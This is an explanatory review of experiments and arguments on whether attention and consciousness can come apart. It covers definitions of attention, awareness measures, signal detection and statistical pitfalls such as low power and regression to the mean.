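# Dissociations between attention and consciousness: how they are tested and what they show

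## What is claimed when attention and consciousness are said to come apart

Attention is the selection of some information over other information for further processing. Consciousness, or awareness, is having a subjective experience of something. In ordinary life the two mostly occur together. Someone may sit in a room all afternoon with a dusty bookshelf in view, yet seem to see the dust only when they attend to it. But a person absorbed in a novel still seems to be dimly aware of the lamp and the wall behind it, while attending to neither.

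The second case is harder to be sure of than the first, because checking whether one is aware of the wall requires attending to it. In *Attention and Consciousness*, the philosopher Christopher Mole (2008), who supplies the dust example, cites work by Eric Schwitzgebel in which people who use both words competently disagreed about whether they had been aware of things before attending to them. Researchers have therefore turned to laboratory experiments to test whether attention can work on something a person does not see, and whether a person can see something that gets little or no attention.

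Wilhelm Wundt was already treating attention and consciousness as distinct in 1874. William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is, but ninety years later the psychologist Alan Allport complained, in a passage that Mole quotes, that his colleagues were using the word as a code name for consciousness. By 1994 Michael Posner, a pioneer in the study of visual attention, was openly connecting the two, arguing that a science of consciousness without the brain networks of attention would be as empty as a science of life without DNA. Much of the later argument starts from *Attention and consciousness*, a short article in which the neuroscientists Koch and Tsuchiya (2007) held that the processes are distinct and that experiments can separate them.

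### What the two words cover

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like. Access consciousness is the availability of its content for report, reasoning and action. Suppose a clock strikes while someone is reading, and at the fourth stroke she realises that it has been striking for a while. If the first three strokes sounded like something to her before she noticed them, she had phenomenal consciousness of them without access. Whether this ever happens is disputed, and it is hard to test because the best evidence about what people experience is what they report. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that reporting is a hallmark of access. Koch and Tsuchiya state their claims in terms of phenomenal consciousness, yet most of their evidence consists of what viewers could or could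 not report and discriminate. A viewer who reports nothing certainly lacks access, but concluding that she also had no experience requires a further inference.

"Attention" also has several meanings. Koch and Tsuchiya mean selective attention and set aside general alertness, though Posner counts alerting as one kind of attention. Top-down attention follows a person's goals, as when someone scans a crowd for a friend. Conspicuous stimuli, such as a flickering light among steady ones, capture bottom-up attention. Kinds of attention also differ in what they select. Spatial attention selects a place, feature-based attention selects a property such as red or upward motion wherever it occurs, and object-based attention selects a whole object. Someone looking for a red car in the left half of a car park is using top-down attention that is both spatial and feature-based.

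These divisions matter because a result for one kind of attention need not hold for another. *Introduction to research topic* (Tsuchiya and van Boxtel, 2013) summarises work by Ana Chica and Paolo Bartolomeo, who concluded that top-down attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, while bottom-up attention is necessary but not sufficient.

### Necessity, sufficiency and dissociation

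Attention is necessary for consciousness if nobody is ever conscious of a thing without attending to it, and sufficient if nobody ever attends to a thing without being conscious of it. Both claims are universal, so one clean counterexample refutes either, and no number of supporting cases proves them. In the "invisible gorilla" experiment of 1999, which The Transmitter describes in *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests*, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit among the players. This result fits the claim that attention is necessary, but it fits equally well with Mole's weaker claim that attention is necessary for noticing only some things, including very unexpected ones.

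An experiment clearly shows attention without consciousness only if people attend to the same thing they fail to see. In *Attention in the absence of consciousness?*, a 2008 letter answering Koch and Tsuchiya, Mole objected that people in the relevant experiments attend to a *place* and fail to see an object there, as when someone attends to their blind spot and misses a dot. He granted that some of the experimental results are surprising and need a more complicated explanation than the blind spot does, but he denied that any of them requires people to attend to something they do not experience. Koch and Tsuchiya replied that the hidden object, unlike the dot, has effects that depend on attention, even though viewers cannot discriminate anything about it, including its location. The two sides still disagree about whether such effects make the object itself a target of attention.

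The word "dissociation" comes from the study of brain damage. One lesion impairs speech production but spares comprehension, while another does the reverse. Neuropsychologists infer from such a pair that the two functions are relatively independent. They often also assume that the mind consists of separate modules, but *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that this assumption has been heavily criticized. In the debate about attention and consciousness, a single dissociation means that only one of the two occurs without the other, and a double dissociation means that each does.

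Attention without consciousness shows that attention is not sufficient for consciousness, but attention might still be necessary, as one of several things that an experience requires. *Task-induced attention load guides and gates unconscious semantic interference* reports that attention altered how participants processed stimuli they did not see, and acknowledges that this result is compatible with the view that nothing enters consciousness without some attention. Only consciousness without attention would count against that view, and it has proved much harder to demonstrate.

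### Koch and Tsuchiya's four cells

Koch and Tsuchiya begin by arguing that attention and consciousness are different processes because they have different functions. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, carrying about a megabyte of raw information per second, and no brain can fully process all of it in real time. Attention deals with this overload by selecting some of the information. They suggest that the functions of consciousness include summarising the state of the organism and its surroundings and making that summary available for planning.

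This part of the argument has two weaknesses. Koch and Tsuchiya only surmise what the functions of consciousness are, and a difference in function would not show that attention and consciousness ever occur apart. A car's engine and alternator have different functions but run together. The case for dissociation therefore rests mainly on the experiments, which Koch and Tsuchiya sort by whether the percept or behaviour requires top-down attention and whether it necessarily gives rise to consciousness. The table below gives one of their examples for each combination.

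| | Might not give rise to consciousness | Gives rise to consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| **Top-down attention not required** | Formation of afterimages | Gist of a scene |
| **Top-down attention required** | Priming | Detection of unexpected and unfamiliar stimuli |

The bottom right is the familiar case. An unfamiliar object that appears without warning goes unseen unless the viewer attends to it.

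Priming, at the bottom left, is a change in the response to one stimulus caused by an earlier, related one. Lionel Naccache and colleagues hid a digit from viewers by flashing patterns before and after it. The unseen digit still affected responses to the next digit, but only if viewers were attending when the pair appeared.

The afterimage example, at the top left, can be confusing because people do see afterimages. In this example, they neither see nor attend to the pattern that produces the afterimage. In 2007 Koch and Tsuchiya only surmised that a pattern could leave an afterimage under those conditions. In *Consciousness and attention*, van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch (2010) cited an experiment in which it did.

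The controversial claim, at the top right, is that people can be conscious of something with little or no top-down attention. People who briefly see an unexpected photograph can say roughly what it showed, and 30 milliseconds are enough to take in the gist of a scene. Koch and Tsuchiya argue that this is too short for top-down attention to play much of a role, and that attention, which enhances one part of an image, would help little with a property of the whole. They also point out that, on the leading account of how attention works in the brain, it settles competition between stimuli. A single bar on an empty screen has no competitor, so there should be little need for attention, yet people see the bar perfectly well.

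A final argument is that attention and awareness can have opposite effects. Viewers who attend to a pattern get a weaker and briefer afterimage from it than viewers who do not. Hiding the pattern from awareness also weakens the afterimage. So attending to the pattern weakens the afterimage while seeing it strengthens it, which would be strange if attending and seeing were one process. But the two findings came from separate experiments, and Koch and Tsuchiya concede that in none of their examples of opposite effects had anyone varied attention and awareness fully independently.

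### How much "near absence" can show

Koch and Tsuchiya claim that people can be conscious of some things in the *near absence* of top-down attention. This is narrower than the slogan "consciousness without attention", and it does not extend to other forms of attention.

Researchers restrict the claim to top-down attention for a practical reason. They can change a viewer's goals without changing the display, but to change bottom-up attention they usually have to change the stimulus or its timing, which may also change how visible the stimulus is. Tsuchiya, Block and Koch write in *Top-down attention and consciousness* (2012) that they do not think anyone can dissociate bottom-up attention from consciousness.

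The claim is limited to the "near" absence of attention because experimenters cannot be sure they have withdrawn all of it. They give viewers a demanding task at the centre of gaze and flash a picture off to the side. Viewers can still tell whether the picture contains an animal, though they cannot tell a red-green disc from a green-red one. Koch and Tsuchiya admit that some top-down attention may still reach the side picture. Van Boxtel and colleagues make the more general point that no objective behavioural test distinguishes very little attention from none.

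If recognising an animal requires only a little attention, and people can still spare that much during the experiment, then attention is still necessary and the experiment shows only how little is enough. Van Boxtel and colleagues conclude that attention is not strictly necessary for consciousness, but the evidence they describe supports only the weaker claim that people need much more attention to see some things than others.

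Tsuchiya and colleagues hope to reduce attention to zero in animals, where light-controlled switching of nerve cells might shut off the feedback from higher regions that carries top-down attention into visual cortex. Researchers could then test whether the animal responds to a stimulus it cannot attend to. But in 2007 Koch and Tsuchiya had imagined much the same experiment in a monkey. They predicted that the monkey would still perform a well-practised discrimination, and they classed this as a case of *no* attention and *no* consciousness. A correct response from such an animal would therefore not by itself show whether it had seen the stimulus.

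### The rival positions

On the identity view, attention and consciousness are the same process. Posner and Mole are usually cited for this view, but neither fits it well. Posner's comparison with DNA makes consciousness depend on attention, which is a weaker claim than identity. Mole holds that attending to something is one way of being conscious of it, so attention always brings consciousness, but that people are also conscious of plenty they do not attend to. De Brigard and Prinz come closest to the identity view in *Attention and consciousness* (2010). They argue that perceptions become conscious when, and only when, attention makes them available to working memory, but they leave open whether attention *is* consciousness or a separate process that always brings it about.

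One position is that attention is **necessary but not sufficient** for consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues hold that a stimulus becomes conscious only if it is strong enough and top-down attention amplifies it. A strong stimulus that gets no attention stays "preconscious", available but not experienced. Michael Cohen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2012, partly by disputing the evidence from second tasks. *Recent evidence that attention is necessary, but not sufficient, for conscious perception* (2020) calls this the leading consensus view, but a review that argues for a view is not the best evidence of how widely it is held.

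**Double dissociation.** Koch and Tsuchiya hold that each process can occur without the other, subject to the limits just described. So does the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who ties experience to feedback within visual cortex and argues that attention later selects what a person can report. Maier and Tsuchiya (2020) defend the separation on neural grounds in *Growing Evidence for Separate Neural Mechanisms for Attention and Consciousness*. However, separate mechanisms would not establish a double dissociation, because one could still depend on the other.

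### Why it matters for finding consciousness in the brain

A neural correlate of consciousness is the minimal brain activity jointly sufficient for a given conscious experience. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* (Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard, 2014) describes the standard way to look for one, which is to show people the same stimulus many times and compare brain activity on the trials when they were aware of it with activity on the trials when they were not. But people are likely to see a faint stimulus more often when they happen to be attending, so the comparison picks up attention as well as awareness. It also picks up the act of reporting, and the data don't show which of the three the extra activity reflects.

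Tsuchiya and van Boxtel describe two interpretations of activity in the network linking prefrontal and parietal cortex. Daniel Bor and Anil Seth found the network active both in studies of attention and in studies of consciousness, and took this as a sign that attention is an important and necessary aspect of consciousness. Catherine Tallon-Baudry, who argues against so close a tie, points out that most studies had not varied attention and consciousness independently, so the overlap could result from how the studies were designed.

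The remedy is to vary both attention and visibility, which gives four conditions: seen and attended, seen and unattended, unseen and attended, and unseen and unattended. Koch and Tsuchiya (2012), in *Attention and consciousness*, discuss a rare brain-imaging experiment that does this. In their view, the results support the hypothesis that visual consciousness does not arise from neurons in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. They also think the results require reinterpreting many earlier studies.

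How far experiments can separate attention from consciousness depends on how the two are related. If attention is necessary for consciousness, investigators can hold attention steady while visibility varies, but they can never produce a stimulus that is seen with no attention at all. If attention and consciousness are identical, they cannot be separated, and the overlap in the prefrontal and parietal network is expected.

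## Decide what will count as attention

William James defined attention as the mind's taking possession of one object among several "in clear and vivid form". If clarity and vividness are features of experience, this definition rules out attention without awareness before any experiment is run. Other definitions do not mention experience, and under some of them attention without awareness is fairly easy to find.

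Three findings show how much depends on what counts as attention. Patients with blindsight have damage to primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, yet they respond to stimuli there with above-chance accuracy. They respond faster to a target in this region when a cue signals where it will appear. People with normal vision can categorise a scene while doing a demanding task at the centre of their vision, as in the animal-spotting experiments that Koch and Tsuchiya cite. In the attentional blink, people who have just picked one target out of a rapid stream fail to report a second that follows about 200 to 500 milliseconds later, although there is evidence that they process the meaning of words they miss.

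### Six definitions and their tests

Some theorists treat attention as a limited resource. In 1958 the psychologist Donald Broadbent compared perception to a telephone exchange, in which a large-capacity system handles everything that reaches the senses and passes some of it to a second system with a much smaller capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on attention, Broadbent's followers held that people attend to whatever gets through this bottleneck. (Broadbent himself seldom used the word "attention", and when he did he mostly meant the mechanisms that decide what gets through.) Later theorists often describe a pool of resources that a person can divide between tasks. They usually test for interference. If a second task makes performance on the first worse, they conclude that both draw on the pool. Visual search is another test. According to *Visual attention*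 (Woodman, 2026), a review of the field's terms and methods, when people look for a red vertical bar among bars that are red or vertical but not both, each extra bar typically adds 10 to 50 milliseconds to the search.

In the **biased competition** account, which Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed in 1995, attention is the effect of many brain mechanisms that settle competition between stimuli. Woodman describes an example from recordings in monkeys. A neuron in V4, a region partway along the visual pathway, might fire strongly for a red vertical bar and weakly for a green horizontal one. When both bars lie in the patch of the visual field that the neuron responds to, it fires at roughly the average of the two rates. But when the monkey is searching for the red bar, the neuron fires as if that bar were there alone, and when the monkey is searching for the green bar, the rate drops.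 On this account, researchers can test for attention without a report of experience, by checking whether the response to several stimuli moves towards the response to one of them.

**Availability to working memory.** The philosopher Jesse Prinz defines attention as the process that makes a perceptual representation available to working memory, the small store that holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. The natural test is whether the person can keep the information in mind and report it after a short delay.

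**Selection for action.** The philosopher Wayne Wu takes this definition from earlier papers by Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann, as he explains in *What is Attention?*. Someone reaching for one of several mugs must let that mug's position guide her hand, and not the positions of the others. Mental acts such as reasoning count as actions too. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu argues for a weak form of the definition, on which selecting something for action is sufficient for attending to it, though a person might also attend in some other way to something that doesn't guide what she does.

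**Priority.** The philosopher Sebastian Watzl holds that attention is the activity of regulating what he calls priority structures, which order the parts of a person's ongoing mental life by priority (*Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*). His example in *Structures of the Mind* is a reader who stops organising her visual world around a text and organises it around the colour of her window instead. Her mental states stay the same, but the relations between them change. It is less obvious how to measure this, because priority might affect her speed, her accuracy, or only how things seem to her.

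**Cognitive unison.** In *Attention Is Cognitive Unison*, Mole says that a person performs a task attentively when none of the mental resources that could serve the task is busy with something else. Attention is then a feature of how someone does a task, and only indirectly a relation to a stimulus. Mole compares it to the unison of an orchestra, which no single player produces, so he thinks looking for a process of attention is a mistake.

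### What each definition implies about the three findings

The table applies each definition to the three findings. Its verdicts are inferences, and the people who proposed the definitions might dispute some of them.

| Definition | Does the blindsight patient attend to the cued, unseen target? | Does the viewer attend to the scene she categorises during a second task? | Does the viewer attend to the word she misses in the blink? |
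|---|---|---|---|
| Limited resource | Yes | Little or not at all | No |
| Biased competition | Unclear | Little or not at all | No |
| Availability to working memory | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Selection for action (weak form) | Yes | Yes | No verdict |
| Priority | Yes, if unconscious states count | Yes, at low priority | At low priority, if unconscious states count |
| Cognitive unison | To the task; unclear for the target | Depends on what counts as one task | Depends on what counts as one task |

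A patient with blindsight responds faster to a target in a cued place. If the patient also responds less well to targets elsewhere, this is what one would expect from someone directing a limited resource. On Wu's definition this also counts as attention, because the target guides the patient's response. On Prinz's it does not, because the patient cannot hold the target in mind and report it. Biased competition gives no clear answer, since a target that appears alone has no competitor. On Watzl's definition the answer depends on whether an unconscious perception belongs to the patient's mental life and can have a place in its ordering. Mole can allow that the patient performs the task attentively and attends to the target's location, but still deny, as he did in his reply to Koch and Tsuchiya, that the patient attends to the target itself.

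Viewers categorise the scene about as well with the central task as without it, so they seem to use little of any limited resource on it. There is also little competition to resolve if the scene is far from the other items. But viewers do report the category, so it must have been available to working memory, and it guides their response, so Wu's condition is met too. Watzl can say that the scene has a place in the viewer's priorities, below the central task. On Mole's definition, a viewer with two tasks does not categorise the scene attentively, because the central task is using resources that could have helped. But if "do both" is a single task, those resources are serving it, and she may be performing it attentively.

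*The missed word.* One common explanation of the blink is that the first target uses up a limited resource. Another is that the second target is easily disrupted by the items around it, which fits biased competition. On either account, the second word does not receive attention. The same is probably true on Prinz's definition, though he requires only that the word be *available* to working memory, and a word could be available without the viewer storing it. Wu's weak form states a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so it doesn't settle whether a word that guides no response is attended. On Watzl's definition, the word might still have a low priority, if unconscious states have priorities at all. On Mole's, the answer again depends on how one counts tasks. If finding the second word is a separate task, the viewer does not perform it attentively, because she is still busy with the first.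 If finding both words is one task, she may perform it attentively and still miss the second word.

The same data lead to different conclusions depending on how attention is defined. Under the resource definition, the blindsight result shows attention without awareness, and the scene result shows awareness with little or no attention. Together they come close to a double dissociation. Under Wu's definition, the findings show attention without awareness but not the reverse. Under Prinz's, none of the three findings separates attention from awareness.

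### Does Prinz win by definition?

The obvious objection to Prinz's definition is that it makes dissociation impossible. People can report only what reaches working memory, so if attention is what makes information available to working memory, they will never report anything they did not attend to. A similar objection applies to the "late selection" theories of the 1960s, which hold that people process nearly everything automatically and that attention determines only what they become conscious of and remember.

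The complaint does not strictly apply to Prinz. He defines attention in terms of working memory, not experience, so evidence could still separate attention from consciousness. People might hold information in working memory without experiencing it, or have experiences whose content never becomes available to working memory. Lamme thinks the second actually happens, which would make Prinz's view false. In practice, this is hard to test because most experiments measure awareness by report, and reports draw on working memory, so the same answer from a viewer is used as evidence of both attention and awareness.

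Prinz's best reply is that those who disagree with his analysis "could simply drop the term 'attention'", as he writes in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Without the term, his claim is that people are conscious of perceptual information when it becomes available to working memory, and the truth of that claim doesn't depend on how attention is defined.

The reply protects Prinz's theory of consciousness, but once he has dropped the word "attention", he can no longer cite the theory as a reason to think that attention, in the sense that cueing experiments measure, always brings consciousness. Wu has also questioned whether Prinz's process can explain everything that attention does, and a brain-imaging experiment by O'Connor and colleagues suggests a reason for doubt. They measured activity in the lateral geniculate nuclei, the relay between the eyes and visual cortex,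 while checkerboard patterns appeared in one half of the visual field. What participants attended to affected both the baseline activity there and the response to a pattern. In one condition, participants were attending while they waited for a pattern, so there was not yet a pattern to make available to working memory.

The charge of stipulation has more force against the psychologist Giorgio Marchetti's paper *Against the view that consciousness and attention are fully dissociable* (2012). Marchetti distinguishes focused from diffused attention and high-level from low-level attention, and holds that consciousness always requires some form of attention. When people grasp the gist of a scene without focusing on any part of it, he attributes this to diffused attention. When top-down attention affects something that people do not see, he concludes that the attention was low-level, meaning below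 a certain threshold. Either explanation could be right in a given case. But if the only sign that attention has crossed the threshold is that the person sees the stimulus, no experiment could count against the view.

### Control and focus

Marchetti (2026) has since argued, in *Conscious experience and emotion*, that claims of consciousness without attention confuse two components of attention. The *control* of attention brings items into focus or keeps them there, and depends mainly on frontal regions of the brain. The *focus* of attention is the state in which about three to five items at a time are accessible and combined, and it centres on the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. The sound of a slamming door can enter the focus without deliberate control. Marchetti argues that Koch, Tsuchiya and others have at most found consciousness without *control*, and that nobody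 is conscious of anything outside the focus.

He takes the distinction from Cowan, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Theories of Consciousness From the Perspective of an Embedded Processes View* (2024), who also apply it to attention without awareness. They suggest that in blindsight the frontal regions make the surviving subcortical pathways more sensitive at the cued place, but the cortical route to the intraparietal sulcus is not working. The patient's focus of attention may include the expectation of a target, but the target never enters the focus. They explain masked words in much the same way. A word shown too briefly for people to detect reliably can still prime the response to a related word. On this account, people attend to the word's location, but the word never enters the focus.

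The distinction is reasonable, since steering a process is different from its outcome. It also lets Marchetti redescribe every apparent dissociation. If people seem to attend to something they do not see, he can say they have control without focus, and if they seem to see something they do not attend to, he can say they have focus without control. These redescriptions would explain nothing if the only evidence that something was in focus were that the person was aware of it. Cowan and colleagues avoid that problem, at least in principle, by tying the focus to a brain region and a capacity. It would count against their theory if someone clearly saw an object while the intraparietal sulcus had no functional connection to the areas representing it.

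They are also more cautious than Marchetti. Their theory says the focus is needed for access consciousness, but they leave open whether rudimentary phenomenal consciousness could exist without a focus like that of adult humans. They suggest that a whole scene might be phenomenally conscious while only its summary properties and a few of its elements are accessible. Someone who accepts this can agree with their whole account of the focus and still believe in experience outside it.

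### Is attention one thing?

Some researchers think the search for a definition is misguided. In *No One Knows What Attention Is* (2019), Bernhard Hommel and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using "attention" as the label for a specific functional or neural system and instead study the selection processes that matter for behaviour and the many systems that carry them out. In *Stop Paying Attention to Attention* (2021), Britt Lab also favours eliminating the term, and argues that psychology is prone to this kind of confusion because it lacks a theoretical basis.

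If they are right, the question of whether attention is necessary for consciousness has no single answer, though it might have several. According to Tsuchiya and van Boxtel, Posner pairs three senses of "consciousness" with three kinds of attention: being awake with alerting, sensory awareness with orienting, and voluntary control with executive attention. He claims that the brain mechanisms overlap within each pair. Researchers could test this claim separately for each pair without believing that attention as such exists.

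Ruth Rosenholtz, who studies peripheral vision, banned the word "attention" from her laboratory for a year. Her objection, set out in *Visual Attention in Crisis*, matters more for experimenters because it concerns the measures. Visual search and second tasks are both used to test which discriminations need attention, but their results conflict. Search suggests that recognising scenes needs attention, because finding one kind of scene among others is hard, but second tasks suggest otherwise, because people can easily categorise a single scene while doing a central task. She attributes the conflict to clutter. Away from the centre of gaze, she argues, the visual system keeps statistical summaries of whole patches of the image, so crowded items blur together, and search displays are usually more crowded than second-task displays. If this is correct, the ease of categorising a scene may reflect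 peripheral vision more than attention, and the "little or not at all" in the table is less secure than it looks.

In a commentary, Ma, Kim and Varastegan reply that attention is a resource-limited process, that the limits of peripheral vision do not replace it, and that dismissing it outright would leave a conceptual gap. But Rosenholtz does propose a limit on how complex a task a person can perform. She wants researchers to explain what they can by perception before they appeal to any further mechanism.

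In *We know what attention is!*, Wu (2024) argues against the sceptics that researchers already agree on more than they realise, because the standard experimental tasks have a specific functional conception of attention built into them. In Wu's view, anyone who accepts the tasks as valid probes is committed to that conception. In a cueing task, for example, participants have to choose their response using the target rather than anything else on the screen. This is a good argument that experimenters share a sufficient condition for attention, but it is less help to someone who needs to show that attention was *absent*.

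Woodman calls James's definition "both misleading and accurate". It misleads psychologists into assuming that the scientific term means what they intuitively take it to mean. He notes that some clinical researchers and sports psychologists do use "attention" for something close to awareness, whereas most cognitive scientists who study it mean selection. Yet he describes the mechanisms of visual attention as selecting which inputs people process to the level of awareness, store in memory and act upon. This is unobjectionable as a description of what usually happens, but using it as a definition would bring awareness back into the meaning of "attention".

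### A measure that does not depend on awareness

Experimenters have to specify what the person is meant to attend to (a place, a feature or an object), and they need a measure of that attention that doesn't depend on whether the person saw the stimulus. They can make progress without settling whether attention is one thing.

Cueing can provide a measure of attention that doesn't depend on whether people say they saw the targets. The experimenter calculates the difference between responses to targets in cued and uncued places. The shift in a V4 neuron's firing is another such measure, but it requires recordings from inside the brain. In people, Woodman and Steven Luck have used electrical recordings to follow attention as it moves between possible targets during a search. The drop in performance when people do a second task can also be used, provided that the displays being compared are equally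 cluttered and equally far from the centre of gaze.

A measure of this kind must be able to show both that someone attended to a thing they missed and that they did not attend to a thing they saw. Delayed report, the natural test for Prinz's definition, cannot show attention to a missed thing, because people do not report what they missed. Wu's weak form cannot show that attention was absent, so anyone who uses it to argue for awareness without attention has to add a claim about what attention *requires*.

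## Measure whether the stimulus was seen

Evidence for either dissociation depends on knowing whether people saw the stimulus, and their own reports can be wrong. A cautious viewer may deny seeing something she saw faintly, which can be mistaken for attention without awareness. A less cautious viewer may say "yes" on a hunch, which can be mistaken for awareness without attention.

Studies of unseen stimuli usually pair a measure of awareness with an indirect sign that people processed the stimulus, such as priming. In hidden-digit experiments like Naccache's, participants typically say as fast as they can whether the visible digit is larger or smaller than 5. If they respond faster when the hidden digit is on the same side of 5 as the visible one, they must have processed it, but researchers still need to find out whether they saw it.

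### Ways of hiding a stimulus

In backward masking, another pattern appears a fraction of a second after the stimulus. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that masking depends on recurrent signals, which run from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones. These signals take time, so the first forward sweep of activity may be unaffected by the mask and still prime a response.

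In crowding, a stimulus appears away from the centre of gaze, among close neighbours, and viewers typically notice that something is there but cannot tell what it is. The usual explanation is that the visual system registers simple features and then fails to keep one object's features separate from its neighbours'.

Continuous flash suppression hides an image shown to one eye by flashing changing patterns to the other. It can keep the image out of sight for seconds, whereas masking works only if the image is shown very briefly. Because the two eyes' images compete, researchers usually think the suppression begins early, in or near primary visual cortex, though later stages may contribute.

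The choice of technique affects what an experiment can find. Researchers who use masking tend to report more unconscious processing than those who use interocular suppression, such as flash suppression. An unseen word that produces no priming under flash suppression might still produce some under a mask. In *Invisible, but how?*, Dubois and Faivre (2015) describe wide agreement that people process simple visual properties of invisible stimuli, but dispute over whether they process higher-level ones.

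### Asking people what they saw

Subjective measures rely on people's descriptions of their own experience, such as saying "I saw it", rating visibility on a scale or rating confidence in an answer. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, report how 32 researchers voted on ways to measure awareness. The Perceptual Awareness Scale was preferred by 78%. It has four levels: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience.

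The main weakness of all these measures is the *criterion problem*. Two people can have the same faint experience, but only one of them may report it. A scale with intermediate levels lets people report a faint experience as faint, but they still have to decide how faint is too faint to report.

The second level of the scale, a "brief glimpse", is especially hard to classify. Most of the group thought it should not count as unaware. A minority replied that someone can glimpse a digit without seeing whether it is larger than 5, and if that property causes the priming, she was unaware of the relevant property. The wording also matters, because "I vaguely saw something" is a different report from "I saw something but have no idea what it was". If a paper pools the two lowest levels or does not print the instructions, readers cannot tell which of these its participants meant.

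### Making people choose

With an objective measure, participants must answer a question about the stimulus, such as whether the hidden digit was larger or smaller than 5, even if they think they are guessing. If they do no better than chance, the experimenter concludes that they did not see the stimulus.

Requiring chance performance can be too strict, because unconscious processing may also improve guesses. A patient with blindsight who guesses well about a target would count as aware of it, even if he denies seeing it. To meet this standard, experimenters may also hide a stimulus so thoroughly that it has no effect, and then wrongly conclude that unconscious processing is weak.

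An objective test can also be too lenient. Someone who glimpses the eyes of a face may be unable to say whether the face is male or female, but what she glimpsed may still influence her next response. Stockart and colleagues therefore recommend asking about the same feature that is supposed to produce the indirect effect. It is easy to spot in a methods section when the priming depends on one property and the awareness question concerns another. People who take the awareness test at the end of a long session may also be tired or bored, and do worse than they could have earlier.

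### Separating sensitivity from caution

Signal detection theory measures how well someone tells a stimulus from its absence, separately from how willing they are to say "yes". It assumes that every trial produces some internal evidence. The amount varies because of noise, so a blank screen sometimes produces more evidence than a real stimulus. The viewer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds their criterion.

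The experimenter needs two proportions. The hit rate, H, is how often the viewer says "yes" when there is a stimulus, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is how often she says "yes" when there is none. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average evidence on stimulus trials and on blank trials, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is 0 for a neutral viewer, positive for a cautious one and negative for a lenient one.

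Suppose a viewer says "yes" to 40% of stimuli and 5% of blanks. Since z(0.40) is about −0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, her d′ is about 1.39 and her c about 0.95. She denies seeing most of the stimuli but is fairly sensitive to them. The table compares her with three other hypothetical viewers.

| Viewer | "Yes" to stimuli | "Yes" to blanks | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
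| Neutral | 75.7% | 24.3% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Insensitive | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.25 |

The first three viewers differ only in how cautious they are. The cautious and insensitive viewers report the same number of stimuli, but the insensitive viewer's answers are unrelated to whether a stimulus was there. If the cautious viewer had to say which of two intervals contained the stimulus, the theory predicts that she would be correct about 84% of the time.

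These calculations require catch trials, on which no stimulus appears. Without them, researchers can count how often people said "no" but can't tell whether those people were insensitive to the stimulus or cautious about reporting it. Researchers have recently applied the same analysis to people who say they missed an unexpected object.

The theory does not determine which evidence is conscious. The cautious viewer may have had faint experiences that she chose not to report, or she may have had no experience on those trials and guessed with the help of unconscious processing. Stockart and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no definitive way to decide between these interpretations. They recommend collecting both kinds of measure. If a study has only one, they recommend describing the stimulus as "subjectively invisible" or "objectively indiscriminable", depending on which measure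 was used.

In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a commentary on their paper, Phillips replies that deep disagreement would persist even if everyone followed the recommendations. This seems right for cases like the cautious viewer's. More trials would measure her d′ more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether she had an experience when she said "no". They would still establish how much she could discriminate, which many studies have not done.

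### Why a non-significant test does not show absence

Suppose a participant makes 80 forced choices between two options. To score significantly above chance on a one-sided test at the 5% level, she needs at least 48 correct answers. If her true accuracy is 55%, she will reach that score about one time in five. An experimenter who treats a nonsignificant score as evidence of unawareness would therefore record her as unaware about four times in five.

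This problem can affect a whole literature, as Shanks (2016) describes in *Regressive research*. He and two colleagues pooled 67 experiments on whether people learn repeated layouts in a visual search without knowing it. Every experiment had found a non-significant awareness score, but the pooled data showed a small and reliable degree of awareness. The tests had an average power of about 0.2, so they would have detected a real effect about one time in five.

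Awareness tests often have fewer trials than the tests of processing they accompany. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies that averaged about 82 trials for awareness and 335 for processing. A reader has reason to be suspicious when a paper reports "p > 0.05" for awareness from few trials and gives no confidence interval.

Showing that awareness was absent requires a different test. In an equivalence test, the researcher states in advance the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit no awareness with how well they fit a specified level of awareness. Either method can also show that the data are too weak to support either conclusion.

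### The trap of picking out the unaware

When a group as a whole performs above chance on the awareness test, researchers often keep only the participants who scored at chance and look for priming in them. But low scores come partly from low awareness and partly from bad luck. Selecting the lowest scorers therefore tends to select people who had bad luck, and they would probably score higher if tested again, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

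Shanks simulated 200 participants whose priming and awareness both depended on a single underlying quantity. If that quantity was zero, the model predicted neither priming nor awareness, so it excluded unconscious priming. He then added random error to each measure. Average priming was 101 milliseconds across all participants. It was still 64 milliseconds among those with awareness scores of zero or below, most of whom had some true awareness.

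When both scores are expressed in standard deviations from their means, a participant's expected priming score equals their awareness score multiplied by the correlation between the two. A noisy awareness test lowers this correlation, so the average priming of the group selected as "unaware" stays closer to that of the whole sample. If awareness scores were random, the "unaware" group would show as much priming, on average, as everyone else.

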